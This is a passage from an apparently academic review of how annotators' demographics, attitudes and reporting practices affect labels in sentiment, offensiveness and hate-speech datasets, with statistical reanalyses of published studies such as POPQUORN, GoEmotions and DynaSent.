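Prabhakaran and colleagues used this dataset to see whom a majority vote represents. They reduced the five-point scale to positive or negative, took the majority label for each text, and measured each annotator's agreement with it using Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. About a third of the annotators had very low agreement, below 0.3. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did conservatives (0.40), moderates (0.42) and liberals (0.38).

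The racial difference is small compared with the spread within each group. The standard deviation was about 0.26 for both, so in a random pair of one White and one Black annotator, the White annotator would agree with the majority more only about 55 per cent of the time. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreement. Black annotators may have read the texts as more positive than the majority did, more negative, or differently with no consistent direction.

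The published test's degrees of freedom imply 2,390 annotators, about 900 more than the 1,481 in the dataset. If this is a misprint, the result stands (p = 0.03 for the comparison of Black and White annotators). If the test counted some people twice, the same averages with the correct number of annotators would give an overall p-value closer to 0.10 than to the published 0.02, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

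Biester and colleagues looked more closely at gender in the same dataset, with 736 men and 744 women, and in three others that covered emotion in news headlines, similarity between words, and whether a writer believes a statement. They kept the five-point scale and compared each annotator with a group answer that excluded that annotator's own label. In each dataset, they tested whether men and women agree equally well with everyone else, whether women agree more with women than with men, and whether men agree more with men than with women. They found no significant difference in any of the 33 tests. Both men and women tended to agree more with the combined answer of the whole pool than with that of their own gender, presumably because averaging over more people reduces noise.

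The paper's one significant result is that men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose neutral or the two extremes (p = 0.02, after correcting for 11 tests). However, Biester and colleagues decided what to test after looking at charts of the same data, which makes a small p-value easier to get. The difference also might not change the average rating, since milder positives and milder negatives can cancel out, and it would mostly disappear if a dataset maker merged the labels into positive and negative.

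None of this contradicts the gender difference in ratings of the video clips, because Ding and colleagues measured whether men or women gave higher sentiment ratings on average, and Biester and colleagues never tested that. The two studies of the age dataset also used the same annotators, so they are not independent evidence. Neither study compared annotators by age, although texts about growing old seem best suited to that comparison.

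### Offensiveness and politeness

Larger differences appear when people judge how offensive a comment is. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations from 1,484 Prolific workers recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from "not offensive at all" (1) to "very offensive" (5). In another, 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 work emails, also on a five-point scale. Both tasks asked for the annotators' personal opinions.

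Dividing each gap by the length of its scale makes the results roughly comparable with those for sentiment. The POPQUORN age rows compare the age bands that gave the highest and lowest ratings, which exaggerates the effect of age.

| Judgment | Groups compared | Gap in points | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Ding and colleagues) | 40 years apart in age | 0.18 | 3% |
| Sentiment (Ding and colleagues) | Women and others | 0.07 | 1% |
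| Politeness (Pei and Jurgens) | Ages 50–54 and 18–25 | 0.31 | 8% |
| Politeness (Pei and Jurgens) | Black and White | 0.13 | 3% |
| Politeness (Pei and Jurgens) | Women and men | 0.04 | 1% |
| Offensiveness (Pei and Jurgens) | Ages 60–64 and 25–29 | 0.49 | 12% |
| Offensiveness (Pei and Jurgens) | Black and White | 0.29 | 7% |
| Offensiveness (Pei and Jurgens) | Women and men | 0.02 | under 1% |

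Black annotators rated the same comments as more offensive than White annotators did, and the same emails as more polite. People in their early sixties gave the highest offensiveness ratings. Gender made little difference in either task, although the few non-binary annotators rated comments 0.24 points less offensive than men did. Education made no significant difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with a college degree rated emails 0.15 points less polite than people who had finished only high school.

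Some of these differences are less certain than they look. Pei and Jurgens's model has a separate baseline for each comment or email but none for each annotator, so it treats 50 ratings from one person as if they came from 50 people. If a tenth of the variation in ratings comes from personal habits, such as a general tendency to rate high, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large as the published ones. The differences between Black and Asian annotators on offensiveness (0.18 points) and between men and women on politeness would then no longer be statistically significant. The difference between people in their early sixties and those aged 18 to 25 (0.31 points) would remain significant.

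Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the original scores for the Reddit comments. White annotators' averages correlated 0.66 with the original scores, and those of Black and Asian annotators only about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens conclude that White people probably did most of the original scoring. But as in the video study, the groups had unequal numbers of raters, and averages from fewer raters are noisier. Each comment had fewer than nine ratings. In a sample that mirrors the US population, five or six of these would come from White annotators and about one from a Black annotator. With an alpha of 0.29, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between a single rating and the original scores, even if Black and White annotators judged every comment alike. Unequal numbers can therefore explain nearly all of the gap in correlations, but not the difference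 in average ratings, because having fewer raters adds only random error.

POPQUORN also includes a task with right answers, in which 459 people marked the words in a passage that answered a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher than those who had finished only high school, and Hispanic annotators scored about 0.09 lower than White annotators, a pattern that Pei and Jurgens connect with unequal schooling in the United States. Groups can therefore differ in their reading test scores as well as their opinions, which matters to a requester who uses such a test to choose annotators for a sentiment task.

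### Why the results differ

Topic is one reason group differences vary between labeling tasks. Biester and colleagues point out that hate speech attacks people for traits such as race, gender or sexual orientation, so readers who belong to the targeted group have reason to see it differently. Film reviews rarely give readers such a reason. POPQUORN allows a fairly clean comparison because its offensiveness and politeness tasks used the same platform, similar questions and scales of the same length. The gap between Black and White annotators was about twice as large for offensiveness as for politeness, while education mattered only for politeness. The size of a group difference in one kind of judgment is therefore poor evidence of its size in another, even when annotators use the same kind of scale.

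The choice of items adds to this. Pei and Jurgens picked many moderately offensive comments because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most for those, whereas Ding and colleagues drew their clips at random. Many of those clips would have been plainly positive or negative, which leaves less room for groups to disagree. A sentiment dataset full of sarcasm and faint praise might show larger differences than MOSEI did.

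The wording of the question probably matters too. POPQUORN's question was "how offensive do you think it is?", which invites a personal view, while Ding and colleagues told annotators to set their own opinions aside and judge the speaker's attitude. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful tweets, annotators agreed much more when they were given written criteria. Asking annotators to judge someone else's attitude may also raise agreement, though by less. No study has yet asked the same people both questions about the same sentiment items, so the size of this effect is unknown.

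Several of the null results come from studies that had little chance of detecting a difference. Six annotators, three men and three women, labelled the headlines that Biester and colleagues analysed. There are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so even a consistent gender difference would be hard to tell from the effect of one or two unusual individuals. Larger studies can also miss small differences. If the true gender gap for the video clips is the 0.066 points that Ding and colleagues estimated, an exact repeat of their study would have only about an even chance of finding it significant, so a null result would not refute their finding.

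Running many tests has the opposite effect, because a researcher who runs twenty at the usual threshold of 0.05 can expect about one false alarm. Biester and colleagues corrected for this. Ding and colleagues do not report a correction, although their model covered five characteristics: age, gender, ethnicity, cultural background and education. Dividing the threshold by five gives 0.01, which the age difference meets (p < 0.001) and the gender difference does not (p = 0.037). In POPQUORN, 34 of the 48 published comparisons fall below 0.05, where chance would produce two or three, so false alarms from repeated testing cannot explain most of these results. The bigger concern is that the standard errors ignore each annotator's habits.

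## How much of the disagreement does demography explain?

A difference between two groups can be statistically significant and still be too small to help predict how a particular person will label a sentence. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people rate a sentence on a five-point scale. Group A averages 3.6 and group B averages 3.4, with a standard deviation of about one point in each group. The standard error of the 0.2-point gap is about 0.045, so the gap is more than four standard errors wide and would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

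But if one person from each group rates the sentence, the person from group A gives the higher rating only about 56 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses ratings without knowing the raters' groups will typically be off by 1.005 points, and knowing the groups reduces that error to 1.000 points.

The earlier formula split a rating into the target population's average $M$, a group shift $s_g$, a personal shift $t_i$ and random error $e_i$. $M$ is the same for everyone who rates a sentence, so all the disagreement comes from the other three terms. Group membership explains this share of it:

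$$\frac{\text{Var}(s_g)}{\text{Var}(s_g) + \text{Var}(t_i) + \text{Var}(e_i)}$$

In the example the share is 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent. Recruiting more people would make the gap more statistically significant, but the share would stay at about 1 per cent.

### Dividing up the variance

A variance decomposition estimates such shares from real labels. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, fitted one to English and Spanish tweets, each labelled sexist or not by six people. They attribute 92 per cent of the variance to the tweets and 8 per cent to demographic factors, but their own estimates do not support that division. This table gives the shares calculated from their published variances.

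| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total | Share within one tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 79% | – |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% | – |
| Individual annotator | 5.54 | 13% | 63% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 8% | 37% |

The 92 per cent is the sum of the first three rows, so it includes differences between individual annotators. The other 8 per cent is the residual, which this type of model fixes at 3.29 regardless of the data. Demographics enter the model as coefficients and have no row in the table.

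A large share for the tweets is also a poor guide to disagreement, since it mostly reflects that some tweets are more sexist than others. The last column excludes the tweets' share. Among people judging the same tweet, consistent personal leanings account for 63 per cent of the remaining variance, even after the model has allowed for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

Some of the demographic coefficients are large but hard to interpret individually. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist, while annotators living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe. Many annotators presumably belong to both groups, and multiplying the two effects gives them about 0.3 times the odds of White annotators living in Europe.

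*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variation among people judging the offensiveness of the same item is explained by each demographic characteristic. No single characteristic explained more than 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN or 1.7 per cent in a dataset of chatbot conversations. The highest figure, 6.2 per cent, came from D3CODE, whose annotators live in 21 countries. Overall agreement ranged from 63 to 71 per cent, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

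Even shares this small can go with sizeable gaps between groups. If two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question and half of all the answers are yes, the share of variance that group membership explains is the square of the difference between the two groups' proportions of yes answers. A share of 2.6 per cent then corresponds to a gap of 16 percentage points, such as 58 per cent of one group calling a comment offensive and 42 per cent of the other. A share of 6.2 per cent corresponds to a gap of 25 points.

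In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings with a model that, unlike the original, gave each annotator a separate baseline. They found that no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own, either in POPQUORN or in a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 annotators. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could miss a modest real difference. They did find that the older the annotators were, the more their ratings rose with the number of hateful words in a comment.

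### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what a person does from what that person's group does on average. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but a particular White annotator may not be. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much information about annotators' groups improves a model already trained on their individual labels.

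One study used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people on social media comments. The baseline model had a shared component that read the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. The researchers then added layers shared by everyone in a demographic group, such as all annotators aged 25 to 34. Because extra layers might help just by making the model bigger, they also trained a version that assigned annotators at random to groups of the same sizes.

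The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women's labels, the F1 score (here out of 100) was 62.2 with the baseline, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men's labels the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. Age, education and sexual orientation made no significant difference either.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested one characteristic at a time, so the experiment could not detect patterns specific to combinations, such as older women without a degree. Each annotator also supplied only about 17 training labels. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that this is too few to train a separate layer for each person, and that the design therefore hid the value of demographics. A badly trained final layer could obscure a group signal, but group membership should be most useful when a model has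 little data on the individual, so the shortage of labels also gave the group layers a good chance to help.

### Attributes as name tags

A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), addressed both concerns. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual annotators' labels in five tasks. One was sentiment, with the 60,654 labels for tweets and blog posts about age. The model received the text alone, or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the annotator, or both. A single model handled all the annotators in a task, so there was no need for a separate layer for each annotator.

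When the model predicted how annotators in its training data would label new texts, the four attributes improved its predictions a little and the annotator ID improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For annotators who were not in the training data, neither the attributes nor the ID improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. An ID cannot help predict a new annotator's labels, but the attributes should help if people who share them label alike.

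To find out why attributes had helped with familiar annotators, the researchers separated people with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. The gains were largest for people with unique combinations, with no consistent gain for the others. The model had apparently used the attributes to identify individuals. If only one annotator is a Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about older people, women or Black readers. The researchers acknowledge that people with rare profiles might also have unusual experiences that shape their labels, but this would not explain why the attributes didn't help with unfamiliar annotators.

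Demographic groups can differ in how they label tweets even when demographics don't help predict individual labels. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 52 per cent of another would call a tweet positive. The best guess for a member of either group is "positive", so adding group membership to a model would not change its predictions or its score. But if one group were overrepresented among the annotators, the eight-point gap would still shift the average label.

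### Studies that find a gain

Several newer studies report that demographics do help. Zhang and Çöltekin combined many more attributes, including political ideology, sexuality and income. They also trained their model to represent annotators similarly when they agreed and differently when they disagreed. With their preferred text encoder (the component that turns text into numbers), their model scored an F1 of 0.725 on hate speech, against 0.415 for a model given only the text. Their appendix repeats the comparison with two other encoders.

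| Text encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with attributes | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Most of the headline gain comes from an unusually weak text-only model. With the other encoders, adding annotator attributes improves the score by about 0.01 for hate speech, which is less than the variation between training runs, and by about 0.03 for toxicity. Even this comparison favours the attributes, because the text-only model was trained on majority votes and the model with attributes was trained on individual labels.

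The same annotators appear in training and testing, so a long list of attributes can again identify individual annotators. The only model in the study that used annotators' identities had a separate output for each person and scored 0.608 on hate speech and 0.543 on toxicity. But it had about ten training labels per person for hate speech and seven for toxicity, so another model's higher score does not show that group patterns matter more than individual habits.

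Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, gave a model both the annotator's identity and demographics, which it used to route each item to specialised sub-networks. On a toxicity dataset with 17,172 annotators, it beat an existing model that used identity without demographics. The two models also differed in architecture, so the improvement cannot be credited to demographics alone. When Wang and colleagues later ran the model on their three offensiveness datasets, its balanced accuracy was 50.5 per cent, where chance gives 50. Their test used different datasets and a yes-or-no format, so it casts more doubt on how well the method transfers than on the original result.

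In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) split a hate-speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 random ways. For each split, they compared a simple model with and without annotators' demographic attributes, always testing on new annotators. The attributes tended to help when the training labels were consistent, the test comments were contentious and the training set was large. Cai and Zafarani then built a model that relies on the text when the text is clear and uses demographics mainly when it is not.

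The score is AUC, which for these labels is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a randomly chosen hateful example above a non-hateful one. For new annotators, demographics added between 0.16 and 0.32 points to a score of about 87. The model could not have made this gain by recognising individual annotators, so it may well be a real group effect, but it is tiny. On POPQUORN, where the same annotators appeared in training and testing, the gain was 2.27 to 4.16 points.

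Cai and Zafarani also shuffled the attributes among annotators. In one favourable example, adding the real attributes raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while adding shuffled ones lowered it to 64.5. The real attributes therefore carried information about the labels. But when the same annotators appear in the training data, the attributes may help partly by identifying individuals. In the study's closest equivalent to a control for identity, an existing model scored 71.5 on POPQUORN with annotator IDs and 72.3 with attributes instead. This favours attributes, but the ID version did no better than other models that used only the text, so it had probably learned little about individual annotators.

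Wang and colleagues found that telling language models about an annotator's background barely affected their predictions for individuals, with balanced accuracy going from 58.7 to 58.9 per cent across nine models. Background information helped much more when the models predicted the share of all annotators who would find a post offensive, with the mean squared error falling from 0.191 to 0.132. The researchers attribute the difference to individual quirks largely averaging out over many annotators, so a small group effect that is invisible in one label can show up in an average of 80 labels.

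The explanation is correct, but it may not account for all of the improvement. A model given no information about the annotators gives much the same answer for each of them, so its estimate of the share offended will be close to 0 or 100 per cent. Adding profiles makes its answers vary, which moves the estimate towards the middle, but meaningless variation would do some of this too. Comparing real profiles with shuffled ones would show how much of the improvement comes from the information in the profiles. The study includes neither this comparison nor a model given only the annotators' identities.

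### Attitudes, experience and language

If personal leanings matter more than demographic groups, attitudes are a likely source of those leanings. Across four datasets of harmful language, Maurer and colleagues found that attitudes played a strong role, although the patterns varied considerably. They also cite earlier work in which conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than others did, but rated African American English as more toxic. An attitude can therefore shift labels in opposite directions on different texts. These shifts could cancel out when averaged over a whole dataset, leaving no visible difference between conservatives and liberals.

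Attitude questions can measure nearly the same thing as the labelling task. Someone who says that hate speech is a serious problem will probably label more comments as hateful, but both answers may express the same opinion, in which case one does not explain the other. This hardly matters to a requester who only wants to describe the annotator pool, and for that purpose a question about views may be more useful than one about age.

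Annotators' experience affects their labels most clearly when a text concerns them. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ annotators were especially sensitive to homophobic content. A general sample contains few comments that concern any one group, so a study could find no overall difference even if members of that group read those comments very differently from other annotators.

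The effects of language background can easily be mistaken for those of nationality or ethnicity. In the sexism data, 64 per cent of the annotators of Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24 per cent of the annotators of English tweets came from English-speaking ones. Mohammadi and colleagues assume everyone was fluent. If some annotators missed slang or irony because they were less fluent, part of the apparent effect of region would be an effect of language.

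### What carries over to sentiment

Nearly all of this evidence concerns offensiveness, toxicity, hate speech and sexism. The group differences measured so far are smaller for sentiment, so demographics probably explain even less of the disagreement there. In the video study by Ding and colleagues, ratings rose by 0.0045 points per year of age. If the annotators' ages had a standard deviation of 17 years, roughly that of an adult population, and ratings of the same clip had a standard deviation of one point, age would explain about 0.6 per cent of the variance in those ratings. If the ratings' standard deviation were 0.7 points instead, age would explain 1.2 per cent.

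The fine-tuning experiment is the most direct evidence, because the pattern held for sentiment as well as the other four tasks. But it could not compare young and old readers. The twenty sentiment annotator profiles that the paper lists, ten common and ten rare, are all of people aged 50 or over, so the pool probably contained few young people, if any. The result is better evidence about gender, race and education than about age.

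In sentiment labelling, annotators' personal leanings may have different sources. Some people avoid the ends of any scale, and some rate everything generously. A model given annotators' IDs can learn these habits, which need not reflect any view about the text. Attitudes towards hate speech should matter little for film reviews. Political views could matter a lot when the texts are tweets about a politician, especially if annotators confuse the writer's feelings with their own.

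### What balancing a pool can do

In the earlier example, groups A and B averaged 3.6 and 3.4. If the target population is half A and half B, a pool made up only of A rates the sentence 0.1 points too high. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups removes this bias but slightly increases disagreement. The standard deviation rises from 1.000 to 1.005 because the pool now contains the difference between the groups as well as the differences within them. The average of three annotators would still typically miss the population's average by 0.58 points. Only more annotators per sentence, or more consistent ones, would reduce that error.

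Balancing an annotator pool corrects only for the characteristics the requester chooses. A pool that matches the population in age and gender can still differ from it in political views or experience, and those differences may matter more than age or gender.

A skewed pool still matters, even though demographics explain only a small share of the variance. In the yes-or-no example, group membership explains 2.6 per cent of the variance and the groups differ by 16 percentage points. If the population is evenly divided between the groups but 80 per cent of the pool comes from one of them, the pool's average will be off by about 5 points.

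## What is known about who labelled existing datasets

To work out that a pool is off by five points, a requester has to know how much of it came from each group. Published papers seldom report this. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited eight years of papers from the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes sentiment analysis.

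### What papers report about their annotators

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation" and found 1,603 usable papers from 2018 to 2025. One paper may describe several labelling jobs by different people, so they counted annotation tasks and found 2,667. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 26 categories of information from each paper, including whether the paper gave the annotators' ages.

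To check the model, people filled in the same form for 72 tasks from 41 other papers and settled their disagreements through discussion. The model's agreement with the settled answers had an average alpha of 0.61, while agreement between two people working separately was 0.59. Both figures are well below the usual standard of 0.8. The model's agreement was much higher for age (0.86) and gender (0.87), and much lower for recruitment (0.38).

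The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the paper reported each detail. The last row covers crowdsourced tasks only.

| Detail | All years | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4 | 86.9 | 91.7 |
| Language proficiency | 24.0 | 17.6 | 26.2 |
| Training | 18.7 | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Country of residence | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 |
| Gender | 6.2 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
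| Age | 5.4 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| Political orientation | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A specific pay figure | 27.9 | 18.1 | 31.8 |
| Screening of crowdworkers | 63 | 52 | 72 |

Recruitment tops the list partly because a paper only has to call its annotators crowdworkers or students to count as reporting it. The audit also counts 40 per cent of tasks as reporting education, but four-fifths of those were counted automatically because the paper described its annotators as experts. For 44 per cent of tasks, the paper did not mention pay.

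The screening figures are the audit's counts divided by the number of crowdsourced tasks. Reported screening fell from 24 to 18 per cent of all tasks, but only because crowdsourcing fell from 47 to 25 per cent. Requesters who use crowdworkers now report screening them more often than before, and far more often than they report the workers' age or gender. Readers of a typical paper can therefore learn that a test excluded some people, but not who those people were.

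The audit classes sentiment as a subjective and social topic, along with hate speech and humour. Papers on these topics reported demographics somewhat more often than other papers did, but their reporting was no better overall. Fewer than 35 per cent identified their annotators as native speakers.

All these rates probably overstate how often papers report such details, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract. Some researchers may have collected details they did not report, but most of those who answered Biester and colleagues' request for annotators' gender had never recorded it.

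Reporting was poor in neighbouring fields too. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier audit of machine-learning papers that used Twitter data. About 75 per cent of the papers with new human labels gave some information about who the labellers were, but none reported what crowdworkers earned.

In 2022 the NLP conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To measure its effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details its paper reported. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, stepped up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

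Scores levelled off even for dataset-building tasks, so the slowdown is not explained by the growing number of conference papers that use annotators to judge a model's output, which report less than papers that build datasets. But the slowdown is weak evidence that the checklist failed, because a rapid rise from a low base, like that of the first four years, tends to slow down anyway.

### Six datasets

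The published details of individual datasets vary just as much. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) contains labels for 58,009 Reddit comments in 27 emotion categories, which are also grouped into positive, negative and ambiguous. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) contains positive, negative, neutral and mixed labels for 121,634 sentences, many of them chosen because a sentiment model was likely to get them wrong. The table compares these two datasets with four introduced in earlier sections.

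| Dataset | Annotators | Labels, checks and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Mechanical Turk workers | Three labels per phrase |
| MOSEI (video clips) | Crowdworkers, with no demographics in the dataset | Three labels per clip, after instructional videos |
| EmoBank | Crowdworkers from six English-speaking countries | About 10% of ratings deleted as suspect; about 1.5 cents per rating |
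| GoEmotions | 82 native speakers of English from India | Three labels per comment, or five if the first three people shared no emotion |
| DynaSent | 1,978 Mechanical Turk workers in the first round and 395 in the second, with no demographics in the paper | Five labels per sentence; removal of workers who disagreed with the majority over 80% of the time; 2.5 cents per label |
| Tweets and blog posts about age | 1,481 people who stated their age, gender, race and politics | About four labels per text |

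The comments in GoEmotions came from English-language Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young and male, and every annotator came from India. Demszky and colleagues cite research in which Indian and American speakers of English distinguished largely the same dimensions of emotion, but that research used recordings of speech, where tone of voice helps. Two groups can recognise the same emotions but differ in how readily they read annoyance into a curt reply, which would shift the average label. Nobody can measure such a shift within GoEmotions, because it has no annotators from other countries.

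### What missing demographics rule out

Suppose the target population is half group A and half group B, but the pool of annotators is 80 per cent A, and 70 per cent of the pool calls a sentence positive. All three rows below would produce the same labels.

| A's members who say "positive" | B's members who say "positive" | Share in the pool | Share in the target population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
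| 80% | 30% | 70% | 55% |
| 65% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |

The requester cannot tell from the labels alone which row is right, or therefore whether the groups differ. If the requester knows that the pool is 80 per cent A, but group B's share of positive answers could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the target population's share could lie anywhere between 44 and 81 per cent. If the requester does not know the pool's mix either, the range widens to between 35 and 85 per cent.

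Reweighting fails for the same reason. It requires knowing who gave each rating, not just the overall mix of the pool.

Without demographics, it is also hard to distinguish a minority reading from an error. Potts and colleagues faced this problem when they removed workers who rarely agreed with the majority. They believe this mainly improved the labels, but acknowledge that some of those workers may have had a genuinely different perspective. Outsiders cannot check whether the removals disproportionately affected one group, because the workers' demographics are missing.

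*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) uses annotators' demographic information to model how each group assigns safety labels, which record whether people consider content harmful. For most groups, the model learned a pattern of calling certain items unsafe that the majority had called safe. The comparison counted disagreements in that direction only, and some would arise by chance in any small group, so it does not show how much of the disagreement reflects a shared view. Sentiment labels probably contain fewer such patterns, since the group differences measured so far are smaller.

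Röttger and colleagues raised agreement by using written criteria and did not remove any annotators, although they did ask them to set their own views aside. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, therefore goes too far in arguing that high agreement scores require removing dissenting annotators or labels.

### Why platform statistics are a weak substitute

When a paper leaves out demographics, surveys of the platform's workers in general give conflicting evidence about who its annotators were. Potts and colleagues cite research that found crowdworkers to be more educated and more often male than the general population. Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer (2017), in *MTurk Character Misrepresentation*, surveyed about 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk, of whom 49 per cent were women and only 13 per cent were 50 or older. But when Ding and colleagues recruited their first annotators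 on Prolific, women supplied 79 per cent of the labels, so correcting for an assumed male majority would have shifted the labels in the wrong direction.

A survey of workers also counts each person once, but workers who label more have more influence on a dataset. The first round of DynaSent contains 508,295 labels from at most 1,978 workers, an average of at least 257 each, yet the median worker labelled 45 sentences. The less active half of the workers therefore supplied under 9 per cent of the labels. If the most active workers were mostly young, the labels would mostly reflect young people's readings, even if the ages of all the workers matched the population's.

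General workforce statistics are even less useful for a small pool of annotators. The 82 people who labelled GoEmotions supplied about 2,600 labels each, so a few unusual individuals could shift the results, whatever the wider workforce looks like. Mechanical Turk closed in September 2026, so nobody can run new surveys of its workers, and only old surveys are available for the many datasets that relied on it.

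### Workers who misstate who they are

Annotators' answers to questions about themselves are not always true, especially when the answer decides whether they get the work. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues first asked their panel of Mechanical Turk workers about their characteristics in surveys with no entry requirement. Later they offered the same people further paid studies open only to certain groups, and counted how many of those admitted had changed their earlier answer. For most of these studies they also ran a version without the requirement, to see how often answers changed for other reasons.

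| Requirement | Panel members who met it | Admitted workers who had changed their answer | Changed answers with no requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Being 50 or older | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Having a Catholic upbringing | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Being a woman | 49% | 25% | 0% |

The 43 per cent is the share of impostors among those admitted, not the share of younger workers who lied about their age. In a panel of 1,000 people, 130 would be 50 or older and 870 would be younger. If all 130 took the study and 98 of the younger ones lied to get in, impostors would make up 43 per cent of those admitted, although only one younger worker in nine had lied. The same number of liars makes up a larger share of those admitted when the group is rarer, which is a problem for a requester who is trying to balance an annotator pool, because the groups in short supply will have the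 highest share of impostors.

The studies were consumer surveys, so they do not show how impostors would label sentiment, but the answers suggest two possibilities. Some impostors seem to have kept their own opinions. Those who falsely claimed a Catholic upbringing agreed less with a statement by the Pope than real Catholics did. If 43 per cent of the supposed over-50s were younger people who labelled like others their own age, a true gap of 0.18 points between the age groups would shrink to about 0.10. Other impostors seem to have acted out a stereotype. Men posing as women liked pink phone cases considerably more than the women did, and this kind of pretence could exaggerate a group difference or create one.

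Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about characteristics in a separate survey, before workers know what will qualify them, and then inviting only those who fit. Ding and colleagues similarly selected annotators using Prolific's profiles. The low rates in the last column of the table suggest that people have little reason to lie when nothing depends on the answer. But those rates measure consistency, and a worker who gives the same false age every time would appear consistent. The researchers had also told the panel that they might link answers across studies, which may have discouraged some people from lying.

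A dataset maker who only wants to record annotators' demographics can ask about them without using the answers to screen people. This removes the main incentive to lie, but the dataset maker then has no control over who takes part.

### What researchers can still do

For new datasets, the simplest improvement is to release more than the final label. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail. Most datasets contain only one aggregated label per text. Some give the distribution of labels, such as four positive votes and one negative. Others give each person's labels under an anonymous ID, and a few also include the annotators' demographics or survey answers.

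Each level of detail allows further checks. A distribution shows which sentences divided the annotators, but not whether the same people kept dissenting. With anonymous IDs, a researcher can check this, and so separate lasting personal leanings from random error or find out whether a few prolific annotators supplied most of the negative labels. Only the fullest level allows comparisons between groups, and even then the groups must be large enough. Prabhakaran and colleagues had to exclude every group with fewer than 50 annotators from their analysis, including Middle Eastern (two people), Pacific Islander (four) and non-binary (one) annotators.

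Labels from individual annotators can also be misused. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which presents a model with a separate output for each annotator, warns that developers could use such a model to identify and exclude the annotators who most often disagree with the majority. That might raise the model's score against the majority labels while removing minority readings more thoroughly than a majority vote does.

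When a dataset has no annotator information, researchers can recruit people whose backgrounds they know to relabel part of it, as Ding and colleagues did with 500 clips from MOSEI. The new averages differed from the original labels by about 0.65 points on the seven-point scale, in both directions. With differences of that size, 500 clips are enough to estimate the average shift between two pools of annotators to within about 0.07 points. This is precise enough to correct a dataset's average sentiment, but not the label of any one clip.

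The new annotators need the original instructions and scale, because otherwise differences in the labels may come from the changed question rather than the new people. Potts and colleagues relabelled the 1,101 sentences that Socher and colleagues had set aside for tuning in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They used new crowdworkers but also replaced the slider with four written options, including "mixed".

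| Original label | Sentences | Same label again | Opposite label | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 444 | 367 | 5 | 72 |
| Negative | 428 | 359 | 2 | 67 |
| Neutral | 229 | 44 | – | 185 |

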